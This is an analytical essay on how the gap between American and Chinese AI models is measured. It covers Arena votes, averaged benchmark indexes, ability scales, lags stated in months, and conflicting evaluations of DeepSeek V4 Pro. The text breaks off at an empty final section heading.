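Arena's votes are good evidence of how much people like the answers models give to their prompts. Visitors ask new questions every day, so developers can't simply train a model on the answers. The votes also cover many questions that have no single correct answer for an automatic test to check. A near tie on Arena is useful information for a company choosing a chatbot to help customers write letters.

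A vote usually follows a short exchange, so voters can't easily judge whether a model could work on a large program for several hours. Voters also miss errors. Someone who asks how much tax they owe probably doesn't know the answer, so if they get two confident but different figures, they may well choose the better explained one even if it's wrong.

Voters seem to notice little of the recent progress. In the November ranking, Claude Opus 4.6 still had 1,503 points, one more than Anthropic's newer and stronger Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Arena added in September, was not among the top fifteen, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took second place that month on Artificial Analysis's test-based index. The best American rating had risen by only 24 points since March, enough to win 53 percent of the votes against the March leader.

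Arena has added other rankings that cover some of what these votes miss. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on real multi-step work, using signals such as whether people download the resulting files or have to correct the model.

### Private testing and Arena's reply

Singh and colleagues accuse Arena of giving a few large companies an unfair advantage. They combined records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They disclose that eight of the thirteen authors work at Cohere, a Canadian company that competes on Arena.

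The main complaint in "The Leaderboard Illusion" is about private testing. A developer can enter several unreleased variants of a model under made-up names, look at the ratings, and publish only the best. The paper reports 27 such variants from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. It reports none from academic laboratories.

This can raise a rating even if the variants are identical, because each measured rating is partly luck and the highest of many ratings tends to be a lucky one. In the paper's demonstration, two copies of the same Cohere model got 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The paper also simulates the effect and gives two estimates of the gain, about 100 points for ten variants and about 50 for twenty.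 More variants should bring a larger gain, so the two estimates must rest on different assumptions.

Arena replied that the ratings of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, and that the paper's simulation used an arbitrary spread. It estimated that a developer who tests 50 variants and collects 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and said this gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it.

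Arena is probably right about luck. After 3,000 votes, the typical random error in a rating is about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical variants would be rated about 14 points too high, close to Arena's figure of 11. A gain of 50 or 100 points is possible only if voters really prefer some variants to others. New votes would not remove that gain, because it would reflect a real preference. But the developer would have selected the published model to please Arena's visitors, and it might be no better at anything else.

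Singh and colleagues also found that access to Arena's data helps developers do this on purpose. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30 percent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its performance on other tasks hardly improved. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but ArenaHard's results closely track Arena's, so such training probably helps on Arena too.

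The developers with the most private variants were all American, so if private testing distorted the comparison between the countries, it probably exaggerated the American lead. An exaggeration of 11 points would be more than a quarter of the 39-point gap. If a developer tested more than ten variants at once, Arena has promised to label the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in after the release. Stanford HAI cites the dispute as a reason for caution in the same chapter that gives the 2.7 percent figure.

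### What goes into an averaged index

An averaged index combines the results of several tests into one score. LiveBench uses questions whose answers a program can check, and its organizers regularly replace the questions to keep them out of training data. Its 2025 edition had seven categories: reasoning, mathematics, coding, agentic coding (programming in many steps with tools), data analysis, language and instruction following. The overall score is the plain average of the category scores.

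Suppose the leader averages 80 across seven categories and another model averages 75.2, which is 6 percent lower. The second model could be 4.8 points behind in every category, or level in six and about 34 points behind in the seventh, which would matter a great deal to a buyer who needed that category.

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis weights its tests unequally. Version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the total.

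| Category | Test | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | business projects with thousands of files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | workflows across several office programs | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode | changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench | tasks on the command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific tasks on the command line | 15% |
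| | CritPt (hard subset) | research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | factual recall, with credit for not guessing | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | very difficult academic questions | 10% |

On most of these tests, zero means that the model solved nothing, so a percentage gap makes more sense here than on Arena. AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience are exceptions. AA-Briefcase produces a rating from comparisons between models, much as Arena does. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from this rating and divides by 2,000 to get a share between zero and one. A lead of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 points on the index, but this figure depends on the company's choice of formula. AA-Omniscience gives a third of its weight to avoiding wrong guesses, so a model that declined every question would in principle get 5 index points.

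The total can hide very uneven abilities. In figures collected by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the French model Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26, but scores 41 for knowledge work and 13 for science.

### How easy tests shrink a gap

A test is *saturated* when it has become so easy that it no longer separates strong models, like CAISI's high-school mathematics problems. If an American model solves 60 percent of a hard test and a Chinese model solves 40 percent, the Chinese score is a third lower. Adding three older, saturated tests, on which the American model scores 98 percent and the Chinese model 96, brings their averages to 88.5 and 82. The Chinese average is then only 7 percent lower, although neither model has changed.

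Small differences near the top can still matter. A model that scores 96% fails twice as often as one that scores 98%, which is important to anyone who leaves it to work unattended. However, faulty questions cause some of the remaining failures. Stanford HAI shows such questions in all nine of the widely used benchmarks it lists.

Removing easy tests has the opposite effect, as happened at Artificial Analysis in spring 2026. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives scores from April 30. On June 16, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1, which replaced three tests with harder ones, changed how the tests were weighted and dropped a saturated test of instruction following.

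| Model | April 30 | June 16 | Below GPT-5.5 in April | Below GPT-5.5 in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 60 | 55 | | |
| Kimi K2.6 (China) | 54 | 43 | 10% | 22% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (China) | 54 | 42 | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 52 | 44 | 13% | 20% |

The gap roughly doubled for Kimi and MiMo without any change in the models. DeepSeek went from last to first among the three.

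The June figures are not necessarily more accurate, because organizers choose new tests partly for how well they separate the leading models, which tends to widen the gaps. Very hard tests can also produce extreme percentages. On CritPt in April, GPT-5.5 solved 27 percent of the problems and the three Chinese models solved between 4 and 12 percent, so even the best Chinese model scored 56 percent lower than GPT-5.5. Someone who mostly needs a model for routine work may learn more from the easier tests, where the models are nearly level.

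The tests keep changing, so a score means little without the version number. In September, Artificial Analysis also dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because of saturation, and version 5 followed in late October.

### Bloomberg Intelligence's series

The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figures in July 2026. The gap had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* gave a new low of about 3 percent, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

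The 3 percent very probably continues the series, because both articles credit Bloomberg Intelligence, cite the same analyst, Robert Lea, and give 9 percent for May. China Daily leaves out the 6 percent for June and does not name the ranking behind the figures. The Next Web says that two Chinese models had entered LiveBench's global ranking, but not that the gap was calculated from LiveBench. Neither article explains whether the gap is in percentage points or relative to the American score. Without these details, a reader can't tell how much of the fall from 9 to 3 percent comes from better Chinese models and how much from saturated tests.

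Another average, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, gave a wider gap for June. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best Chinese model released by the end of the month, scored 51, which was 15 percent below the American leader, Claude Fable 5, at 60. But Claude Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable in mid-June. The best American model people could use at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 56, which reduced the gap to 9 percent. The choice of tests and the choice of leader can each change the gap by more than it changed from month to month in Bloomberg Intelligence's figures.

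The October record also depends on which Chinese model is used in the comparison. China Daily credits DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash with narrowing the gap, but reports that Artificial Analysis rated some models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot above DeepSeek's.

### The leading entries in 2026

No Chinese model was in Arena's top fifteen on November 22, and the fifteenth model was rated 1,493. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, was rated 1,481, so the best Chinese rating was between 1,481 and 1,493.

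In early August, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5 first on the Intelligence Index, with 63 points. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives 60 for Kimi K3, the best Chinese model, that same month. Scores from a common date are more useful than summaries of single releases like those in *The Batch*.

| Ranking | Date | Best American entry | Best Chinese entry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, 1,464 | 39 points, or 55.6% of votes |
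| Arena, text | November 22, 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | 1,481 to 1,493 | 34 to 46 points, or 55–57% of votes |
| Intelligence Index 4.1 | June 16, 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, 44 | 16 points, or 27% |
| Intelligence Index 4.1 | July 17, 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 points, or 5% |
| Intelligence Index 4.1.1 | August 2026 | Claude Opus 5, 63 | Kimi K3, 60 | 3 points, or 5% |

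The gap on Arena was about the same in November as in March. On the Intelligence Index, it shrank from 16 points to 3 between mid-June and mid-July because Chinese developers had released better models. Saturation can't explain the change, since the tests and the American leader's score stayed the same. Version 5 of the index has since replaced those tests, so the August scores can't be compared with those of the American leaders on version 5. Those leaders were Gemini 4 Carbon in October and Gemini 4 Neon, which scored slightly higher, in November.

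## Gaps stated in months: ability scales and trend lines

A gap in months is easier to picture than a gap in percent, and it doesn't depend on where a scale starts. Analysts put models on a scale of ability, then work out how long ago American models reached the level of a given Chinese model. The results published in 2026 range from just over one month to nine. Some of the variation comes from testing different Chinese models. But even for a single model, Kimi K3, one analyst got about one and a half months on one scale and about five on another.

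### CAISI's ability scale

CAISI uses *item response theory* (IRT), a method developed for exams. A student who scores 60 percent on a hard exam may know more than one who scores 80 percent on an easy exam. IRT accounts for this by estimating every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, from the full table of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

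In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used the simplest version, which describes each task by a single number, its difficulty. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability

σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

The function σ, called the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results. This is nearly the formula that Arena uses, with a task in place of the opposing model, and CAISI reports abilities in similar units. A lead of 400 points multiplies the *odds* of success by ten. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 90 percent is 9 to 1.)

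GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times DeepSeek's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90 percent of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. DeepSeek's odds are a fourteenth of that, or 0.64 to 1, so it solves the task 39 percent of the time. The same 460 points can produce a very different gap in success rates on other tasks.

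| Task | GPT-5.5's chance of success | DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 88% |
| Medium | 90% | 39% |
| Hard | 50% | 7% |

On a test with equal numbers of these three kinds of task, GPT-5.5 would score 80 percent and DeepSeek 44 percent, almost exactly their real results on CAISI's unpublished programming test. GPT-5.5's overall odds of success on such a test are only about five times DeepSeek's, because both models do well on the easy tasks. The factor of 14 applies to each task separately. Each model's ability score is uncertain by 28 points either way, so the factor could be as low as 11 or as high as 18.

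One of CAISI's benchmarks has 285 hacking challenges and another has 30 mathematics problems, so counting every task equally would give hacking far more weight than mathematics. CAISI instead gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. DeepSeek's results include three mathematics benchmarks but only one for abstract reasoning, ARC-AGI-2, so that one counted about as much as the three mathematics ones combined.

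A single ability score also relies on the assumption that the same tasks are hard for all models, which isn't true. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, all four in mathematics and science, yet its overall score was 199 points lower because it did much worse at hacking, programming and abstract reasoning.

### From points to months

To turn DeepSeek's 800 points into a lag, CAISI looked for an earlier American model at about the same level and found GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, eight and a half months later. CAISI rounds this to "about 8 months". (DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models only two months old.)

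CAISI also compares trend lines. It defines a country's frontier models as those that beat every earlier model from that country. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a straight line through each country's frontier models since OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to reason at length before answering. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in time, and in May it was also roughly eight months.

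Random error has little effect on these figures. The American frontier gained about 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month, so an error of 28 points in DeepSeek's score changes its estimated lag by about two weeks. The choice of tests can matter more. CAISI found GLM-5.2, from June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks alone, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of four months.

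The improvement from eight months to six looks large for two models with such similar results. GLM-5.2 scored within about two percentage points of DeepSeek V4 Pro on seven of the eight tests that both took, and seven points higher on the eighth, the hacking challenges. By July, CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning from its tests, where DeepSeek had been far behind GPT-5.5, so some of the improvement may come from the change in tests.

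### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's ability score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the index estimates two numbers for each benchmark. The difficulty is the ability a model needs to score 50 percent. The slope describes how quickly scores rise with ability, so a benchmark with a steep slope is good at separating similar models. The expected score is

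σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)).

Models don't all have to take the same benchmarks. People choose the benchmarks but don't set their weights by hand. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. As on Arena, only differences between scores mean anything, so percentages of an ECI score are useless.

Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months. For each day, it measured how long ago the leading American model had last been no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in the spring of 2024, just before a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4.

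Under this method, the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. CAISI measures only on the release date, when a model's lag is shortest. The average lag over all days therefore tends to be longer than the average over release dates, even with the same scores.

Epoch AI also revises scores as new test results come in. In its September 2026 data, DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from May 2024, is 1.6 points below GPT-4 and so no longer counts as a match. The first Chinese model within a point of GPT-4 is now Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which came out a month later.

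Epoch AI's September scores can be used to check CAISI's two lags. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2, between OpenAI's o3-pro (June 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025), so it was 8.5 to 10.4 months behind at release. GLM-5.2 scores 152.0, between GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), so it was 6.9 to 8.3 months behind. Both lags are slightly longer than CAISI's, which is good evidence that CAISI did not exaggerate the gap to please the government it belongs to, even though the two organizations use some of the same tests.

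### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Epoch AI reported that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. These numbers seem to conflict, because the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take nearly seven months.

Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with an earlier closed model if the open one scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. Under this rule, an open model that scores higher in only 10 percent of resamples has caught up, even though it is probably weaker. When Epoch AI instead required the best estimate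 of the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The remaining month is within the margin of error. The 8-point gap could be anywhere from 7 to 11 points, which is 6 to 9.4 months at 14 points a year. The frontier also moves in jumps, so dividing by its average speed gives only a rough answer.

Under the 5 percent rule, less precise scores produce a shorter lag, because a weaker model wins a resample by luck more often. Four months is therefore best read as the shortest lag that the data allow, and six months as the best estimate.

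A reader who saw Epoch AI's seven months for Chinese models up to 2025 and its four months for open models in 2026 might conclude that China had nearly halved the gap. But the two figures follow different rules. Epoch AI's earlier figure for open models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap between open and closed models had grown slightly. (The leading open models are mostly Chinese and the leading Chinese models mostly open, but the groups aren't identical. Alibaba, for instance, kept the weights of Qwen3-Max to itself.)

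### Lags in hacking ability

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them or monitor their use, so the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures the lag of open models as a rough estimate of how long defenders have to prepare. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months.

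The institute didn't fit an ability scale. It compared average success rates directly, using 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, which agrees with CAISI's result. The institute matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, from five months earlier. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, places DeepSeek somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make its lag anything from five months to eight and a half. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells competing closed models.)

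UK AISI also gave the models a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is a little under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was more than seven months, outside the headline range. UK AISI treats these longer tests as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and a model that stalls may lack the ability to plan over many steps rather than hacking skill.

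Kimi K3 came out too late for that study. UK AISI and CAISI tested it jointly but gave no lag in months. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so the estimate had an unusually wide margin of error. On the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

### Which models and dates to count

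DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had evaluated by May, but it may not have been China's best. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4 Pro, and it scores 1.8 points higher on the ECI, between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. That shortens China's estimated lag in April to between 5.0 and 6.4 months. The two models' margins of error overlap, so their ranking could be wrong. Even so, a lag measured from one company's model can overstate the country's lag by several months.

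On the American side, the hardest cases are models that the public can't use. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but offered it only to selected organizations. CAISI's May chart covered only publicly released models, while its July report included Mythos Preview. Adding such a model can raise the American trend line and lengthen a lag measured between trend lines. It doesn't change a lag measured by finding an American model equal to the Chinese one, because that method doesn't use models far above the Chinese one.

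scaling01 separates two questions here. The *backward-looking* gap is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. The *forward-looking* gap is how long Chinese developers will need to match the best American model of today. Nearly all published lags are backward-looking, but people often read them as forecasts. In July, scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161 and projected that Chinese models would reach it in March 2027, which is 11 months after its announcement and about twice Kimi K3's backward-looking gap.

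That projection assumes that both countries' trends continue independently. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that a more important question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Readers can't answer that question from a lag in months if Chinese developers' progress depends partly on American models.

Dates are uncertain too. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before its announcement. Counting from then would lengthen the forward-looking gap from 11 months to more than 12. Analysts mostly use release dates because they are public, but this is a fair comparison only if both countries' developers wait equally long before releasing a finished model. scaling01 thinks that American companies test for safety more thoroughly, and that the true gap could be about a month longer as a result. Epoch AI warns that its figure for open models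 may be too low, because closed developers don't always release their best models.

### Kimi K3 on two scales

scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's lag within days of its announcement on July 16. No earlier American model had exactly its score, so scaling01 took the closest ones above and below it. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 came between Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. On the ECI, it came between GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 5, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 5.

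| Scale | Lag between the two closest American models, months | Lag between the countries' trend lines, months |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 | 2.9 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4–5.3 | 6.1 |

The trend lines give longer lags because Kimi K3 was better than the Chinese trend predicted. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they depend less on when a company releases a model, but admits that they hide sudden changes in pace.

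The choice of scale affects the estimated gap more than the choice of method does. scaling01 considers the Intelligence Index a measure of everyday usefulness, because agent work and short programming problems made up 58 percent of the version then in use. The ECI included harder tests such as FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Kimi K3 did worse on FrontierMath than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Both results could be right, since a model may catch up sooner at common office work than at advanced mathematics.

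scaling01 had to use a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. In Epoch AI's September data the score is 157.3, but other models' scores had also risen, and Kimi K3 is still between the same two American models. Its 90 percent interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The American trend line passed 154.7 about seven months before Kimi K3 came out and 159.7 about three months before, so the uncertainty in this one score covers most published estimates of the lag. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated the lag at four months or more, with six as the best guess.

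Projections from these lines are much less reliable than the lags. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, but never on the ECI. Each line is based on a small number of record-setting models. Epoch AI's American line uses 13, and its projected range for a new frontier model in early December 2026 is 165 to 175 points. At 14 points a year, that 10-point range equals more than eight months of progress, which is longer than most estimates of the gap itself.

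### Is the gap widening?

In October 2026, China Daily described a record-low percentage gap, but by late November Tom's Hardware was warning that Chinese models might fall further behind. Epoch AI's September scores can be used to test the trend up to the summer. The table covers eight models that each set a Chinese record on the ECI. For each one, it gives the gap in points to the best American model when the Chinese model was released, and the lag in months by two methods.

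| Chinese model | Release | Points behind | Months behind, closest American models | Months behind, American trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 3.0 | 1.1–4.3 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | May 2025 | 5.1 | 5.3–8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Jul 2025 | 2.7 | 3.3–3.8 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 4.2 | 6.7–7.2 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 6.9 | 5.7–7.6 | 7.3 |
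| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 2026 | 7.6 | 5.0–6.4 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 8.2 | 5.2–6.0 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 5.2 | 4.4–5.3 | 5.1 |

By all three measures, the gap was wider at the start of 2026 than a year earlier, and it had narrowed again by July, though the narrowing starts at a different time depending on the measure. A typical score is uncertain by about two points, or nearly two months, so the change from one row to the next means little, but the widening during 2025 is probably too large to be chance.

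The answer therefore depends on the dates being compared. The gap has widened since DeepSeek-R1 but narrowed since Kimi K2.5. It has also narrowed in UK AISI's figures for hacking, which put it at six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026. The institute cautioned that this doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 gave a more general estimate of four to eight months for open models, based on other organizations' data.

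The gap in months and the gap in points can also move in different directions. Before reasoning models, the frontier advanced by about 6 ECI points a year, so a seven-month lag equaled 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag equals about 8 points. If a Chinese developer had stayed seven months behind, its gap in ability would have more than doubled. thezvi made the same point about Kimi K3, writing that the gap was fewer months than before but that the months were "denser".

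The newest figure, "up to nine months", comes from the headline of Ahmed's article in Tom's Hardware on November 27. A day earlier, the Russian business site BFM.ru had relayed a Reuters report that Chinese models were slowing down. BFM.ru's *Reuters* (2026) blames tighter American chip controls and OpenAI and Anthropic's crackdown on distillation, the same two causes listed in the Tom's Hardware headline. Reuters is a likely source for the story, but BFM.ru's summary does not mention nine months, so the figure's origin is uncertain. The headline also says only that Chinese models *may* fall that far behind, which makes it a warning and not comparable to CAISI's eight months, which is a measurement.

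Nine months is still a believable upper limit. The American trend line reached Kimi K3's score in about mid-February 2026. If no Chinese developer had released anything better since July, China's lag would have grown by a month every month and passed nine months in mid-November. Any stronger Chinese model released in the meantime would shorten the lag. Epoch AI's September scores can't settle this, because they cover only models released by mid-August, before GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

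## Who ran the test, and under what conditions

About a week after DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, readers could find three estimates of how far it trailed the best American models. DeepSeek's benchmark scores implied about two months, the text of its paper gave three to six, and CAISI measured about eight. All three describe the same model, so the disagreement must come from the choice of tests and how people ran them.

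### Three verdicts on DeepSeek V4 Pro

The main results table in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers 22 benchmarks. Seventeen include a score for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and V4 Pro wins six of these, ties one and loses ten. V4 Pro wins eight of 21 comparisons with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and loses three others by less than half a point. CAISI took these results to mean that V4 Pro roughly matched both American models, which were then about two months old.

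The "3 to 6 months" in the paper's text refers only to reasoning tests. DeepSeek writes that V4 Pro beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on these tests but falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 was 4.4 months old at the time and GPT-5.4 was 1.6 months old, so DeepSeek's estimate puts V4 Pro further behind than its comparison with OpenAI's models suggests.

The paper gives no figure in months for agent work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. It reports that V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 in DeepSeek's internal evaluation and approached Opus 4.5, a model five months older. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, V4 Pro scored 80.6 percent and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 80.8. So even in DeepSeek's own results, the model looks better on a well-known public test than on the company's private ones.

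Commentators have applied DeepSeek's figure of three to six months more broadly than DeepSeek intended. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, applied it to the model as a whole in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), and called it broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months.

CAISI got its eight-month figure by matching V4 Pro's overall ability score with GPT-5's. The nine tests CAISI ran on V4 Pro fall into two very different groups.

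| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing reported bugs in open-source software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | high-school competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
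| PUMaC 2024 | the same | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | the same | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| **Average of these six** | | **92%** | **87%** | **85%** | **88%** |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | inferring abstract rules from a few examples | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
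| **Average of these three** | | **76%** | **56%** | | **41%** |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by an average of 4 points on the first six tests and 35 points on the other three. On the first six, V4 Pro also does about as well as Opus 4.6, which is what CAISI concluded from DeepSeek's data. CAISI's measurements therefore largely agree with DeepSeek's. The longer lag comes mostly from PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, none of which DeepSeek reported.

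### Why the gap is so uneven

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench, though both test software engineering. Chance can't explain the 34-point lead, since the standard error of the difference is only about 6 points. Several other explanations are possible, and each accounts for part of the pattern.

Saturation explains the near ties in mathematics, where GPT-5.5 solves 96 to 100 percent of the problems. It is a less convincing explanation for SWE-Bench Verified, where GPT-5.5's 81 percent left room above it, since CAISI later measured 89.6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. The test could still separate models poorly if most of its tasks are easy for all of them. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini scored 73 percent on it, almost as much as V4 Pro, but dropped to 41 percent on PortBench, much as V4 Pro did.

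**Contamination** is the explanation that people usually have in mind when they contrast public tests with secret ones. SWE-Bench Verified consists of real bugs from 12 popular projects on GitHub, and the projects' own fixes are public too. A company that trains a model on GitHub's code may include the answers without intending to. This could raise the scores of American and Chinese models alike and make them look more similar than they are. PortBench is not public, and CAISI described it and the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used as held-out and uncontaminated. (The ARC Prize Foundation calls that version "semi-private", because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.)

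But of the nine tests, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by the most, 39 points, on CTF-Archive, which CAISI described in July as a public benchmark. CAISI found a similar pattern when it evaluated an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in late 2025. That model narrowly beat GPT-5 on the SMT mathematics problems, 93 percent to 92, but scored 40 percent to GPT-5's 74 on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges.

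There is also some evidence that V4 Pro's high mathematics scores are genuine. DeepSeek tested it on problems from the February 2026 edition of HMMT, a competition held by Harvard and MIT students. The problems were only two months old when the model came out, so they had little time to enter its training data. V4 Pro solved 95 percent and GPT-5.4 solved 98 percent, about the same as they did on older competitions.

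**Tuning** means training a model on the kinds of task that popular tests contain, but not on the test questions. DeepSeek's paper describes a process that would have this effect. The company trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, rewarded each for good results in its field, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. That should produce real skill in those fields, but less in fields without an expert. The paper's examples don't include hacking or abstract puzzles.

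DeepSeek argues that its model can work with more than the company's own software, citing MCPAtlas and Toolathlon, two tests that involve a wide range of outside tools. V4 Pro beat GPT-5.4 on MCPAtlas, 74 percent to 67, and came close on Toolathlon, 52 to 55. These scores are decent evidence that V4 Pro can use unfamiliar tools, but they don't show that it can handle an unfamiliar kind of task.

**Differences in skill** between models also affect rankings, and they don't always follow national lines. Claude Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, 87 percent to 81, but loses to it on PortBench, 61 to 78. An evaluator who used only one of these tests could put either American company ahead of the other. Unlike SWE-Bench Verified, PortBench gives a model credit for the share of hidden checks that its rewritten program passes, so V4 Pro's 44 percent doesn't mean that it finished 44 percent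 of the programs.

Saturation and tuning together probably explain most of the unevenness. Contamination may well have raised scores on SWE-Bench Verified, but these results can be explained without it, and they don't show that DeepSeek trained on test answers. Either way, V4 Pro's scores on familiar tests are a poor guide to how it will do on long, unusual jobs.

### Objections to CAISI's evaluation

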